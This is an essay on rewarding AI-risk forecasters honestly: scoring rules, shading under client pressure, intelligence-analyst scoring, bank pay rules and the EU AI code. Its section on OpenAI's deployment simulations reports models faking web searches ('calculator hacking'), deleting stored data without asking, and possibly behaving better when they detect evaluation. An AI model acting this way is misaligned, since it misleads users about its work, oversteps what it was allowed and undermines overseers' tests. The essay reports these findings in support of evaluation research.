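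The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting an honest belief. To prove this, suppose the forecaster believes the probability of harm is p. The expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The forecaster's report doesn't affect p(1 − p). The other term, (r − p)², is zero if the report equals the belief and positive otherwise, so honesty gives the lowest expected penalty. A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% and reports it expects a penalty of 0.09. Reporting 2% raises that to 0.09 + 0.08² = 0.0964.

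The *logarithmic score* depends on the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. The penalty is −ln r if the harm occurs and −ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. The slope of the expected penalty is (r − p)/(r(1 − r)), which is negative when the report r is below the belief p and positive when it is above, so the expected penalty is again lowest when the forecaster reports honestly. A forecaster who believes 10% but reports 2% raises their expected penalty from about 0.325 to 0.409, an increase of 26%, compared with 7% under the Brier score.

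The two scores differ most when a forecaster dismisses a risk completely. Reporting 0% instead of 10% raises the expected Brier penalty to only 0.10, but it makes the expected logarithmic penalty infinite. A company might want to penalize risk forecasters that severely, but a single mistake could then outweigh years of good work. *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms* (2020) recommends the Brier score because it caps the penalty for any single forecast.

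Both scores reward forecasters for telling risky launches from safe ones, as well as for calibration. Suppose five of a hundred launches go wrong. A forecaster who gives every launch a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which ones to stop, and has an average Brier penalty of 0.0475. Another gives a 50% risk to ten launches, including the five that go wrong, and 0% to the rest. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has a lower average penalty of 0.025.

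### Accuracy pay alongside a client rating

A company might keep its client ratings and add a bonus for accuracy. Suppose it gives accuracy a weight of a, and the client marks the forecaster down by b times the reported risk. Leaving out the part of the Brier penalty that the forecaster can't change, the forecaster will want to minimize

a(p − r)² + br.

Setting the slope to zero gives −2a(p − r) + b = 0, and therefore

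r = p − b/(2a).

If a is 1 and b is 0.16, the forecaster reports 8 percentage points too little, so a belief of 10% becomes a report of 2%. In the running example, 12% becomes 4%. The accuracy bonus reduces the shading but can't remove it, because the squared penalty for a small lie is close to zero, while the client's displeasure starts with the first percentage point. Doubling the bonus halves the bias to 4 points, and getting it down to 1 point takes eight times the original bonus.

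The formula also implies that a forecaster with these incentives reports every risk below 8% as zero. The logarithmic score avoids this. With the same weights, the shading becomes (b/a) × r(1 − r), so 10% turns into 8.7% and 1% into about 0.86%. Part of the improvement comes from logarithmic penalties being larger, which gives the same weight on accuracy more effect. The shading also shrinks with the risk, so small risks stay in the report.

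*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposes a way to cancel the bias. In its example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park if rain is unlikely and in a banquet hall otherwise, and asks a weather forecaster who may be related to the hall's owner. An ordinary proper score isn't enough, because the forecaster can gain by exaggerating the chance of rain. Boutilier would instead pay the forecaster a proper score minus whatever they gain from the mayor's decision, which leaves no reason to lie.

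An AI company could do the same by refunding the client's penalty, but it would have to know the penalty's size. If the penalty is 0.16, a refund of 0.12 still leaves the forecaster reporting 2 points too low, while a refund of 0.20 leads to a report 2 points too high. Boutilier proves that if the decision maker knows each of the forecaster's stakes to within a range of width δ, the forecaster can gain at most 2δ by lying. When a launch team shows its displeasure informally, through remarks and lost assignments, the company can only place the penalty within a wide range.

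Thresholds create another temptation. Suppose the company delays any launch with a reported risk of 5% or more, and a launch is worth 0.0064 to the forecaster, which equals the expected Brier penalty for an 8-point lie. Anyone who believes the risk is between 5% and 13% will then report just under 5%. The penalty is tiny near the threshold, where moving from 5.5% to 4.9% adds only 0.000036 to it. Boutilier points out that a decision maker also loses little from misreports near a threshold, because they are almost indifferent between the options there. That is reassuring only if the threshold is in the right place, and with the losses used earlier, 1 unit for a delay and 100 for a disaster, it should be 1% rather than 5%.

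According to *Forecasting*, it helps to tie a score to the decision the forecast is for. The company could charge its forecasters a small share of its own losses from delays and disasters. A forecaster who believes the risk is 12% would then expect to lose less by saying so than by reporting under 1%. But the forecaster would have no reason to distinguish 2% from 90%, since both lead to a delay. The charge for a disaster may also arrive after the forecaster has left.

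### Attempts to score intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies began checking their forecasts in the 1950s. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its assessments of Communist intentions since 1947. Riehle reports that the committee classed 25 as correct, three as incorrect, and eight as "not yet proved incorrect". It admitted that it had sometimes written so equivocally that it left itself a wide margin of error.

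Sherman Kent's office, which wrote the American National Intelligence Estimates, started similar "validity studies" in 1955. Analysts usually waited six to twelve months and then sorted an estimate's main judgements into right, wrong and unclassifiable. They hoped to calculate a "batting average", the share of judgements that were right. Kent's deputy, Abbot Smith, wrote in 1969 that he had tried this "and it proved to be impossible". Often nobody could find out what a foreign government had decided, or say when a forecast without a deadline had failed.

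A batting average would have been a poor way to reward analysts anyway, because it ignores how confident they were. It also favors reassurance when disasters are rare. Someone who says "no disaster" for each of 100 separate 1% risks will be right about 99 times. The Brier score, where lower is better, penalizes this habit only slightly. Always reporting 0% on such questions gives an average score of 0.0100, compared with 0.0099 for honestly reporting 1%.

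Later reviewers had more success. Mandel and Barnes (2014) studied forecasts by the Canadian government's analysts for the Middle East and Africa, and had two outside experts determine what had happened. According to the results Riehle quotes, the analysts failed to foresee events only 5% of the time and predicted events that did not happen 7% of the time, but only 80% of their forecasts were clear enough to score. In the US, reviewers who tested judgements about the future in a 2016 report found 87% accurate across the intelligence agencies and about 56% accurate at the Office of Naval Intelligence. They called 45% of judgements unclear.

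The Canadian analysts wrote for government clients, so serving a client doesn't rule out accuracy. Mandel and Barnes found that the analysts were, if anything, underconfident, giving probabilities closer to 50% than their knowledge justified. The study's overall figures don't show whether the analysts did as well on questions where officials wanted a particular answer.

IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, tested scoring on a much larger scale between 2011 and 2015. In its tournament, research teams forecast hundreds of world events and received Brier scores. The questions had deadlines and precise criteria, which solved the problem that had stopped the CIA. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers. Its leaders included Philip Tetlock and Don Moore, who had earlier written about bias among auditors. The project selected the most accurate 2% of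 its forecasters each year, and most of these "superforecasters" remained unusually accurate the next year. Brier scores on short-term questions therefore seem to measure a lasting skill as well as luck.

However, the volunteers had no client whose launch their forecasts could delay. The tournament is good evidence that an organization can find accurate forecasters by scoring them, but it provides little evidence about whether scoring would keep them honest if someone with power over their careers wanted a different answer.

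### OpenAI's forecasts of misbehavior

OpenAI has started to score some of its own forecasts using a method called *deployment simulation*, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The researchers take conversations that people had with an older model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next reply. Another model checks the replies for particular kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about using a tool, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations.

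For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior on March 6, 2026, before the model came out. They later improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. If the model misbehaves in K of N conversations and the forecast rate is p, the penalty is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

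which is the logarithmic score averaged over all the conversations.

Across three releases, the researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts. When the real rate of a category of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, while the existing tests did so in 7. Most forecast rates were within two to five times the real ones. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing would change from the previous model worked about as well. The simulation beat that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories but had a slightly worse average score.

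The biggest error in the forecasts for GPT-5.4 was an underestimate of "calculator hacking", in which a model does arithmetic with its web browser while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. Nothing suggests that anyone deliberately lowered the forecast, and the team published the error.

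The team also published two mistakes it found after seeing the outcomes. It had miscalculated the forecasts from the existing tests, and it had mistyped a figure in a way that made the simulation look better. With both corrected, the simulation beat the existing tests in six of nine categories instead of eight. A colleague can find mistakes like these much more easily in a registered forecast with a stated formula than in a holistic judgement that the safeguards are sufficient.

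OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each completed the final step of every task in a simulated workspace. A monitor then checked for behavior that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. If the flags are independent, the difference of 39 is nearly four standard errors (√(34 + 73) ≈ 10.3), so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

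Astra may have behaved better because it detected the test. Its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model showed such awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. OpenAI also asked a model to pick the real version of a task from a pair. The model picked the simulation 42.6% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%.

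These checks are on the simulation: the comparison of 34 flags with 73 is between two simulated models and doesn't test the forecast against what Astra did in real use. OpenAI had tested a forecast against real use for the previous release. Its simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of a similar size when it monitored its employees' use of the model. OpenAI published that forecast even though it was unwelcome. But it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime, and a forecaster whose methods change before every check can't build up a record of accuracy.

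OpenAI uses these scores to evaluate a method, and neither the study nor the two system cards connect them to anyone's appraisal. The scores cover how often a model misbehaves, not how much harm follows. In the running example, the launch team's 3% and the forecaster's 12% are about harm, so this method would inform their disagreement but not settle it.

### Rare events

The most common objection to accuracy scores is that disasters are too rare to score. Suppose each launch in a series has a true disaster risk of 1%. One forecaster always reports 1%, and another always reports 0.1%. How many launches would it take to see that the first forecaster is better?

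The forecaster with the lower Brier penalty is the one whose number is closer to the share of launches that go wrong. The dividing line is halfway between the two forecasts, at 0.55%. The true rate is 0.45 percentage points above that line. Over n independent launches, the standard error of the observed share is √(0.01 × 0.99 / n). For the true rate to be two standard errors above the line,

2 × √(0.0099 / n) = 0.0045,

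so n = 4 × 0.0099 / 0.0045² ≈ 1,956.

It would therefore take about 2,000 independent questions, or 200 years for a company that released ten models a year. The logarithmic score is more sensitive to small probabilities and would need roughly 1,070 questions, which is still far too many. Successive models also share training methods and weaknesses, so real launches aren't independent and the true number is higher.

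Forecasts of larger risks can be tested with fewer questions. In the running example, where the true risk is 12% and a rival forecasts 3%, the same calculation gives about 209 questions. A team could answer that many in a few years if they were about smaller events, such as whether outside testers will break a safeguard within a week or whether a known attack will work on the new model. Supporters of scoring hope that people who forecast frequent events accurately will do the same for rare ones. The tournament results make this plausible for ordinary political questions, but nobody can check it for catastrophes.

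Another answer is deployment simulation, which counts conversations instead of launches. Williams and colleagues had about 700,000 real replies to check their GPT-5.4 forecasts against, so even a behavior that appears in a few replies per 100,000 produces a usable count. But if a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it in a simulation of one million is about 10%. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for it, but acknowledge that this may miss dangers that only a new model's abilities make possible.

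### Warnings that prevent the harm

If the launch team responds to the 12% forecast by adding an identity check, and no serious misuse follows, an accuracy score penalizes the forecaster for a warning that may have worked. Riehle notes that scholars of intelligence call such a warning a self-negating prophecy.

The usual reply is to ask for *conditional forecasts*, which give the risk under each option the company is considering. In the earlier example, these were 12% for launching as planned and 4% for launching with the identity check. The reviewer then scores only the forecast for the option the company chose.

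Othman and Sandholm (2010) pointed out a flaw in this arrangement. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that an ordinary proper score no longer guarantees honesty, because the company takes only one decision and sees only one outcome. In the running example, suppose the company will launch as planned if the forecast for that option is below 15%. An honest forecaster would report 12% and expect a Brier penalty of 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056. If the forecaster says 30% instead, the company adds the identity check, and the reviewer never tests the 30%. The forecaster's honest 4% for launching with the check has an expected penalty of only 0.0384, so the forecaster gains by exaggerating the danger of launching as planned.

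This flaw can favor reassurance just as easily. If a delay would lead to events that are hard to predict, a forecaster can avoid being scored on them by making an immediate launch sound safe. More generally, if a company always takes the option that looks best, its forecasters have no strict incentive to be honest about options they expect it to reject. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) includes this concern in its definition of a fully proper scoring rule, which must reward forecasts that are correct about both what people observe and the alternatives.

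Chen, Kash, Ruberry and Shnayder found a solution, but it requires some randomness in the decision. Suppose the company takes the first option with probability q₁ and the second with probability q₂, and divides the penalty by the probability of the option it took. If the expected Brier penalties for the two forecasts are B₁ and B₂, the forecaster's expected total is

q₁ × (B₁/q₁) + q₂ × (B₂/q₂) = B₁ + B₂.

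The probabilities cancel out, so the forecaster can no longer gain by steering the company toward one option and does best by being honest about both.

The formula only works if every option has some chance of being chosen. That chance can be small, but if the company takes an option only 1% of the time, it must multiply the penalty by 100 when it does. More seriously, the company would occasionally have to release a model it believed to be dangerous, just to keep its forecasters honest. No responsible company would do that, and regulators would be right to object.

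Choosing at random is easier to accept when every option is safe enough. A company that is unsure whether an extra identity check is worthwhile could apply it to a random half of eligible users, then score the forecasts for both groups. AI companies already compare versions of their products this way. But the method can't be used for the decisions that matter most. When OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up the chance to learn how the model would have behaved in public, and it could not have decided at random whether to release the model just to find out.

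### Harms that take years to appear

Some harms, such as a gradual rise in fraud, may take longer to appear than most forecasters stay in their jobs. A company can do part of the scoring sooner by asking forecasters to predict early indicators, such as whether it will have to ban more than 200 accounts for fraud in the first 60 days after a launch.

For such a question to be useful, the forecaster has to say how the indicator relates to the harm. Someone who believes the overall risk is 12% might put the chance of more than 200 bans at 25%, and the risk of serious misuse at 36% if that happens and 4% if it doesn't. The numbers fit together, because

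0.25 × 36% + 0.75 × 4% = 12%.

After 60 days the reviewer can score the 25%, and the company knows whether to worry more. A forecaster who wanted to bring the total down to 3% would have to lower at least one of the three numbers. Lowering the 25% is risky because the reviewer will check it soon, and lowering it alone couldn't bring the total below 4%. Most of the shading would have to go into the two conditional figures, where it could stay hidden for years, so early indicators limit shading but don't prevent it.

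*Reciprocal scoring*, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, does not require an outcome. The organizers ask two separate groups of skilled forecasters the same question and reward each group for predicting the other's median answer. If each group expects the other to be well informed and to try hard, its best guess at the other's answer is its own honest estimate. In an experiment on questions whose answers could be checked, forecasts made under this method were about as accurate as those made under an ordinary proper score.

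This comes close to the arrangement that creates yes-men in Prendergast's model, where a boss pays for agreement with the boss's own estimate. The difference is that the forecaster has to match a second group of forecasters instead of the launch team. The launch team has a stake in the answer and has usually made its view known, while the second group may have neither problem. But if both groups of forecasters know that the launch team is hoping for 3%, each may lean toward 3% because it expects the other to. They would then agree closely and both be wrong. The method also rewards widely shared opinions, so a forecaster who noticed a danger that everyone else had missed would lose points by reporting it.

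A company could reduce these problems by keeping the groups apart, hiding the launch date from at least one of them, and mixing in questions whose answers will soon be known. Forecasters who couldn't tell which questions those were would have a reason to answer every question honestly.

### Who chooses the questions

A proper score gives forecasters a reason to answer honestly, but it doesn't cover questions that nobody asks. In 1951, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had a record of only three clear errors in 36 assessments, yet it had completely missed the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 and North Korea's attack on the South in 1950.

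If the launch team picks the questions, it can leave out the ones whose answers might delay the release. If forecasters pick them, they may be tempted to choose easy ones. An honest forecaster expects a Brier penalty of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even chance and about 0.02 for a 2% risk, so someone who answered only questions with nearly certain answers would look better than a more skilled colleague who answered harder ones. Comparing forecasters fairly requires giving them the same questions or measuring their scores against a baseline for each question, such as the previous model's rate.

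Averaging can hide the results on important questions even when those questions are on the list. In the GPT-5.4 study, the simulation was worse than the no-change assumption at predicting how often the model would make up facts, but better at predicting extremist content. Made-up facts were about 70 times as common as extremist content and affected the total score about 73 times as much. A company that cares more about extremist content would have to give it extra weight, and whoever sets the weights could bias the score almost as much as whoever chooses the questions.

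Williams and colleagues took some precautions against this. They fixed their list of categories before looking at the outcomes, and they searched real conversations for kinds of misbehavior not on the list. They found none in GPT-5.4 above their detection threshold of about 3 per 100,000 replies. They also searched simulated conversations for an earlier model, GPT-5.1, and found calculator hacking, a new behavior at the time that the company could have caught before release. This is only one example, and the behavior was fairly common, so it doesn't show that the search would find a rare and serious one.

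Outsiders could also use public data to make their own forecasts about categories that a company had left off its list. The same researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were less accurate, with an average error of 2.44 times the real rate instead of 1.75, but still informative. Outsiders would need the company's help to check their forecasts against real use.

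### Prizes for the best forecaster

Even a proper score can encourage exaggeration if the company rewards only the forecaster who comes first. Suppose ten forecasters believe that a launch has a 12% chance of going wrong, and the one with the lowest Brier penalty gets a promotion. If all ten report 12%, they tie, and each has a one-in-ten chance of promotion. But if one of them reports 0% instead, that forecaster wins outright if nothing goes wrong, which by their own estimate has an 88% chance of happening.

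The others can reason the same way. If nine of them report 0%, each has a 9.8% chance of winning, and the tenth does better by reporting 100%, which has a 12% chance of winning. None of the ten can then gain by changing their report. The company receives nine forecasts of 0% and one of 100%, although all ten forecasters believe the risk is 12%.

Promotion often goes only to the top-ranked forecasters, which encourages extreme forecasts. Ranking people over many questions weakens this incentive, because extreme forecasts usually fail in the long run. The incentive returns near the end of a review period, when someone who is behind has nothing to lose by gambling. Risk forecasters answer few major questions in a year, so they may face this incentive most of the time.

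Paying each forecaster according to their own score avoids the problem. If there can be only one winner, the company can hold a lottery. With ten forecasters, each would start with a 10% chance of winning and gain or lose a tenth of the difference between the others' average Brier penalty and their own. Because a forecaster's chance falls in direct proportion to their own penalty, reporting 12% is again the best strategy. The company would have to accept that a less accurate forecaster sometimes gets the job.

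## Taking the rating out of the client's hands

A company can also keep its measures of good forecasting but change who applies them. The launch team would still read the forecasts, argue with them and complain about them, but someone else would decide what happened to the forecaster's pay and career. Banks have worked under such rules since the financial crisis, and a European code for AI developers now contains similar but much softer language.

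### How banks must pay their risk staff

Banks call risk management, compliance and internal audit *control functions*, units that check the business rather than run it. In April 2009 the Financial Stability Forum, an international group of financial authorities, published pay principles for large banks, the *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009). The third principle requires a bank to pay its risk staff in a way that is "independent of the business areas they oversee", and the commentary adds that their pay "should not be influenced by personnel in front-line business areas". That commentary would rule out any client satisfaction rating that affected pay. A trading desk could still tell a risk manager that a report was late, but it could not influence the manager's bonus.

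Traders have an unusually direct reason to pressure risk staff, because banks use the risk staff's measurements to adjust the traders' bonuses. The Financial Stability Forum warned against paying risk staff too little, since the job would then attract less capable people and carry less authority.

The Forum soon became the Financial Stability Board (FSB). Its September 2009 standards said that banks should judge risk and compliance staff "principally on the achievement of the objectives of their functions" (FSB, 2009). The EU then put the idea into its banking law. *Article 92 Remuneration policies* requires banks to pay control staff for meeting their own objectives, "independent of the performance of the business areas they control". A committee of the board must directly oversee the pay of the most senior risk and compliance officers. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Control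 Functions* repeats the rule in almost the same words.

The legal text is narrower than the Forum's commentary. It clearly forbids banks from tying a risk manager's bonus to a desk's profits. It has no explicit rule on whether the head of the desk may write a paragraph for the manager's annual review, although a banking supervisor might object, because the same article requires control staff to be independent of the units they oversee. An AI company that wants to protect its forecasters would do better to copy the commentary.

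### Whether strong risk functions reduced losses

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) built an index of how strong and independent the risk function was at 72 large American bank holding companies. The index combined six facts that banks disclose, such as whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives, and whether the board's risk committee met unusually often. They measured a bank's tail risk by the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the crisis had 10.64% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, and a smaller share of bad loans.

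A bank's caution may explain both why it takes fewer risks and why it gives its risk officers more power. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this. The banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 did not strengthen their risk functions more than other banks did afterward, which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change. Further tests indicated that attitudes were not the whole explanation, but Ellul and Yerramilli concede that the effects of a bank's attitude and of its risk function are very difficult to separate.

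The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a cleaner comparison. It required publicly traded bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to add a committee or officer with banks that already had one, and banks just above each threshold with banks just below it. Neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk, and one of the two methods gave weak evidence that appointing a chief risk officer increased it.

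Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, suggest how that could happen. In their account, chief risk officers arrived wanting to maximize return per unit of risk, and so favored new and complex derivatives. They also argue that having a risk officer made others in the bank feel freer to take risks. A launch team could do the same if it came to think of danger as the forecasters' responsibility.

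These findings are compatible if a law can make a bank appoint a risk officer but can't make anyone there listen to the officer. A bank's index score rose with the officer's rank and pay, while the study of Dodd-Frank measured only whether the roles existed. Balasubramanyan and colleagues themselves think other aspects of risk management may matter more.

The risk officer's reporting line may matter. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns in the crisis than other banks, while those whose officer reported to the chief executive had worse ones. Supporters of a separate reporting line would expect this result, but only seven of the 85 banks were in the first group and six in the second.

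None of these researchers recorded who appraised the risk staff or whether trading desks had a say. They studied the standing of the risk function, so they did not test the bank pay rule itself.

### An auditor who reports to the board

Many large companies have an internal audit department whose head reports to the board, usually through its audit committee, rather than to the managers whose work the department examines. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that AI companies should have one too. Schuett borrows a standard model with three lines of responsibility. Product and research teams manage the risks they create, risk specialists advise and monitor those teams, and internal auditors tell the board whether the arrangement works.

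In the running example, the forecaster belongs with the risk specialists. An internal auditor would ask whether the forecaster had followed the agreed method in reaching the 12% estimate, whether the figure had changed after a meeting with the launch team and why, and who had contributed to the forecaster's last appraisal. The auditor would not produce a competing estimate. Auditors could also look for patterns across many launches, such as staff repeating tests after bad results but not after good ones. Schuett expects an internal audit department to give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and to give whistleblowers somewhere to report concerns.

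Schuett also lists weaknesses. Audits add friction, senior managers can capture the auditors, and the auditors' usefulness depends on how well they can recognize bad practice. The last problem may be the worst at an AI company. Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against detailed rules, but no such rules exist for estimating what a new model might do, and the companies themselves call parts of the work subjective. An auditor could confirm that the forecaster had followed every step and still be unable to say whether an estimate of 12% was reasonable.

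### Graded standards and an ombudsman

American intelligence agencies audit procedures and also grade the analysis itself. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe how reliable their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. Reviewers in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence grade finished reports against these standards, so the grade does not depend on whether an official liked the conclusion.

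The directive also asks for accurate judgements, but Riehle reports that the central graders don't grade accuracy. An analyst can therefore get a high grade for a careful forecast that turns out wrong. That is fair in any one case, since good forecasters are sometimes wrong. But a forecaster who deliberately understated a 12% risk as 6% could get the same grade by describing the sources and uncertainties correctly.

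Graders also disagree with one another. In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci and colleagues had fifteen people use criteria based on ICD 203 to rate 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems. Individual ratings were unreliable, but averages over several raters were good, and the researchers recommend using at least three. A standard formula shows why averaging helps. Suppose 40% of the variation in one reviewer's scores reflects real differences between reports, and the rest is noise. With three independent reviewers, the share for their average is

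(3 × 0.4) / (1 + 2 × 0.4) = 67%.

An AI company could assign three reviewers to a handful of major forecasts a year. But averaging their ratings reduces only the errors they don't share. If all three work for the executive who wants the launch, they may all be biased in the same direction.

Curlee points out that the directive binds analysts but not the leaders who suppress their work. Leaders can even use it against analysts, as she thinks the CIA's director did when he retracted 19 reports in the name of objectivity. She wants Congress to put the standards into law and require anyone who recalls or substantially revises a report to give a written reason, preserve any dissents and inform the congressional intelligence committees. An AI company could adopt the same rule for its Capabilities Reports or Risk Reports, with the board in place of Congress. Executives could still overrule a forecaster,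 but they would have to explain why in writing.

Analysts who think someone has distorted their work can complain to an ombudsman. Curlee criticizes this arrangement because the ombudsman works inside the office of the Director of National Intelligence and reports to officials who may be applying the pressure. She calls it "a complaint box held by the perpetrator". She would give the ombudsman the protections of an inspector general and direct access to the congressional committees, and would allow removal only with advance written notice.

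Barry Zulauf's investigation of the 2020 election reports is a partial counterexample, because he criticized his own superiors. But he sent his findings to the Senate in January 2021, when one of the directors concerned had already gone and the administration had days or weeks left. An ombudsman criticizing a director with three more years in office would take a greater risk.

Even a well-protected ombudsman depends on someone noticing a problem. A forecaster who has come to believe the 6% estimate will not complain, and neither will the launch team.

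### The European code for AI developers

The EU's AI Act imposes legal obligations on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models. The EU published a code of practice in July 2025 to help them comply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can show that they comply with the Act by following it, which involves less paperwork and provides more legal certainty than other methods. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list of signatories.

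That chapter, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, asks companies to promote "a healthy risk culture". One example it gives is "setting incentives and affording sufficient independence of staff" who assess risks, to "encourage an unbiased assessment". This is the closest any of these AI rules comes to the bank pay principles, but it is much weaker because it is only one indicator of a healthy culture, not a separate duty. A company that let launch teams rate its forecasters could argue that it met the standard in other ways. The wording does not mention clients, satisfaction or who conducts an appraisal.

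The rules on responsibilities are firmer. Under the code, a company is presumed to have allocated them properly if, among other things, it gives the job of supporting and monitoring risk management, including risk assessments, to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development. A separate person or committee must assure the board that the arrangements are adequate, with support from internal audit or an equivalent. This is close to Schuett's proposal. If OpenAI has folded safety into its research organization, as TNW reported, it would need to give the monitoring role to an executive outside research or show in another way that its responsibilities are clear.

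Under the code, another sign of a healthy culture is that a company does not retaliate against people who inform the authorities about risks they have reasonable grounds to believe in. Its examples of retaliation include dismissal, demotion and, most relevant here, "negative evaluations". But a forecaster who tells a launch team that the risk is 12% has not informed an authority, so a bad review from that team would fall outside the example. Another indicator may help more here. The company can run anonymous surveys asking whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns. These are also satisfaction surveys, but in them the forecasters rate the company.

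The independent experts who led the drafting of the code thought the law on whistleblowers was still too weak. When the code came out, they asked the EU's AI Office to open a dedicated channel for reports about AI, including anonymous ones, and the office opened it that November.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closer to the forecaster's situation. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they warn their superiors or the authorities. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's safety rules. Many unwelcome warnings concern smaller harms. It would also be hard to prove that a launch team gave someone 3 out of 5 as retaliation.

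### Outside evaluators

A company could instead rely on outside evaluators. They don't depend on the launch team for promotion, and a company that softened its own assessment would have to explain why theirs was less favorable. Under the European code, companies give the AI Office any available reports from their outside evaluators, and a company that used no outside evaluators has to justify that choice. The evaluators control the publication of their findings, subject to confidentiality agreements.

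However, the company chooses the evaluator. The code requires it to explain the choice in terms of qualifications. This should discourage it from picking someone incompetent, but does less to stop it from picking someone agreeable. If the company also pays the evaluator, the arrangement resembles the issuer-pays model in credit rating.

Refusing payment would not make an evaluator fully independent, because the company also controls access to the model, and an evaluator who wants to see the next one has a reason to stay on good terms. Even if no one softens the report, the company can weaken the test by handing over the model a few days before launch or providing only a version with its safeguards switched on. The European Commission asks companies to describe the access and other resources they gave outside evaluators. This is useful because a regulator can then see if a reassuring report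 came from three days of limited testing.

The trial in Gujarat is the best evidence that taking both the choice and the payment of auditors away from the client can work, although the regulator there also had the readings checked and rewarded accuracy. In AI, a regulator or a common fund could assign evaluators and pay them. The scheme would also need to guarantee access, because an unreleased model sits on the company's own computers and is harder to inspect than a factory's chimney.

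### What a company could lose

A launch team that cannot affect a forecaster's career can still decide how much to tell the forecaster. It can answer questions slowly, leave the forecaster out of meetings, or mention a new feature only after the assessment is finished. The European code partly addresses this by listing information among the resources that companies must give to people responsible for managing risks. A formal right to information helps the forecaster get documents, but it helps less with the doubts an engineer mentions over lunch.

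Forecasts may also become less relevant. The estimate on Yugoslavia was independent and largely right, but officials found nothing in it to act on. A board committee that reads a few reports a year may admire a forecast that answers the wrong question, because its members don't know what the launch team was trying to decide.

The new rater may want the same thing as the client. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more independent directors did no better in the financial crisis, and did worse in some tests, possibly because boards had pushed for higher shareholder returns, which meant taking the risks that later went wrong. An AI company's directors may be just as eager for a launch as the people preparing it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the board, might be more neutral, but its members are further from the forecasters' daily work.

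A rater could also err toward too much caution. The Financial Stability Forum thought its principles were unlikely to make banks too cautious, because boards know that staff need incentives and supervisors want a profitable industry. This reasoning applies less to a safety committee that will be blamed for any disaster and gets no credit for a successful product. Forecasters who conform to such a committee's views will exaggerate the risks.

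Exaggerated warnings harm the company. With the losses assumed earlier, needlessly delaying a launch with a 0.5% risk loses the company half a unit on average, while launching at a 12% risk loses it 11 units more than waiting. Twenty-two needless delays therefore do as much damage as one suppressed warning of 12%. If suppressed warnings are rare and a nervous committee would delay most releases, the company could be better off with the biased client.

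Splitting the appraisal among several raters would reduce these problems but not remove them. In the earlier example with an accuracy bonus, giving the client's opinion a quarter of its former weight would cut the shading from 8 percentage points to 2.

### Safer ways to ask the client

A company that takes the rating away from the client still needs to know whether its forecasts are useful. It could ask the client only questions that don't depend on the conclusion, such as whether the report came in time and whether the team understood it, but people who dislike one thing about a person tend to mark down the rest. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed students an interview with a lecturer who acted either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version were more likely to find his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, though these were the same in both. A team that has just lost its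 launch date may likewise decide that the report was badly written.

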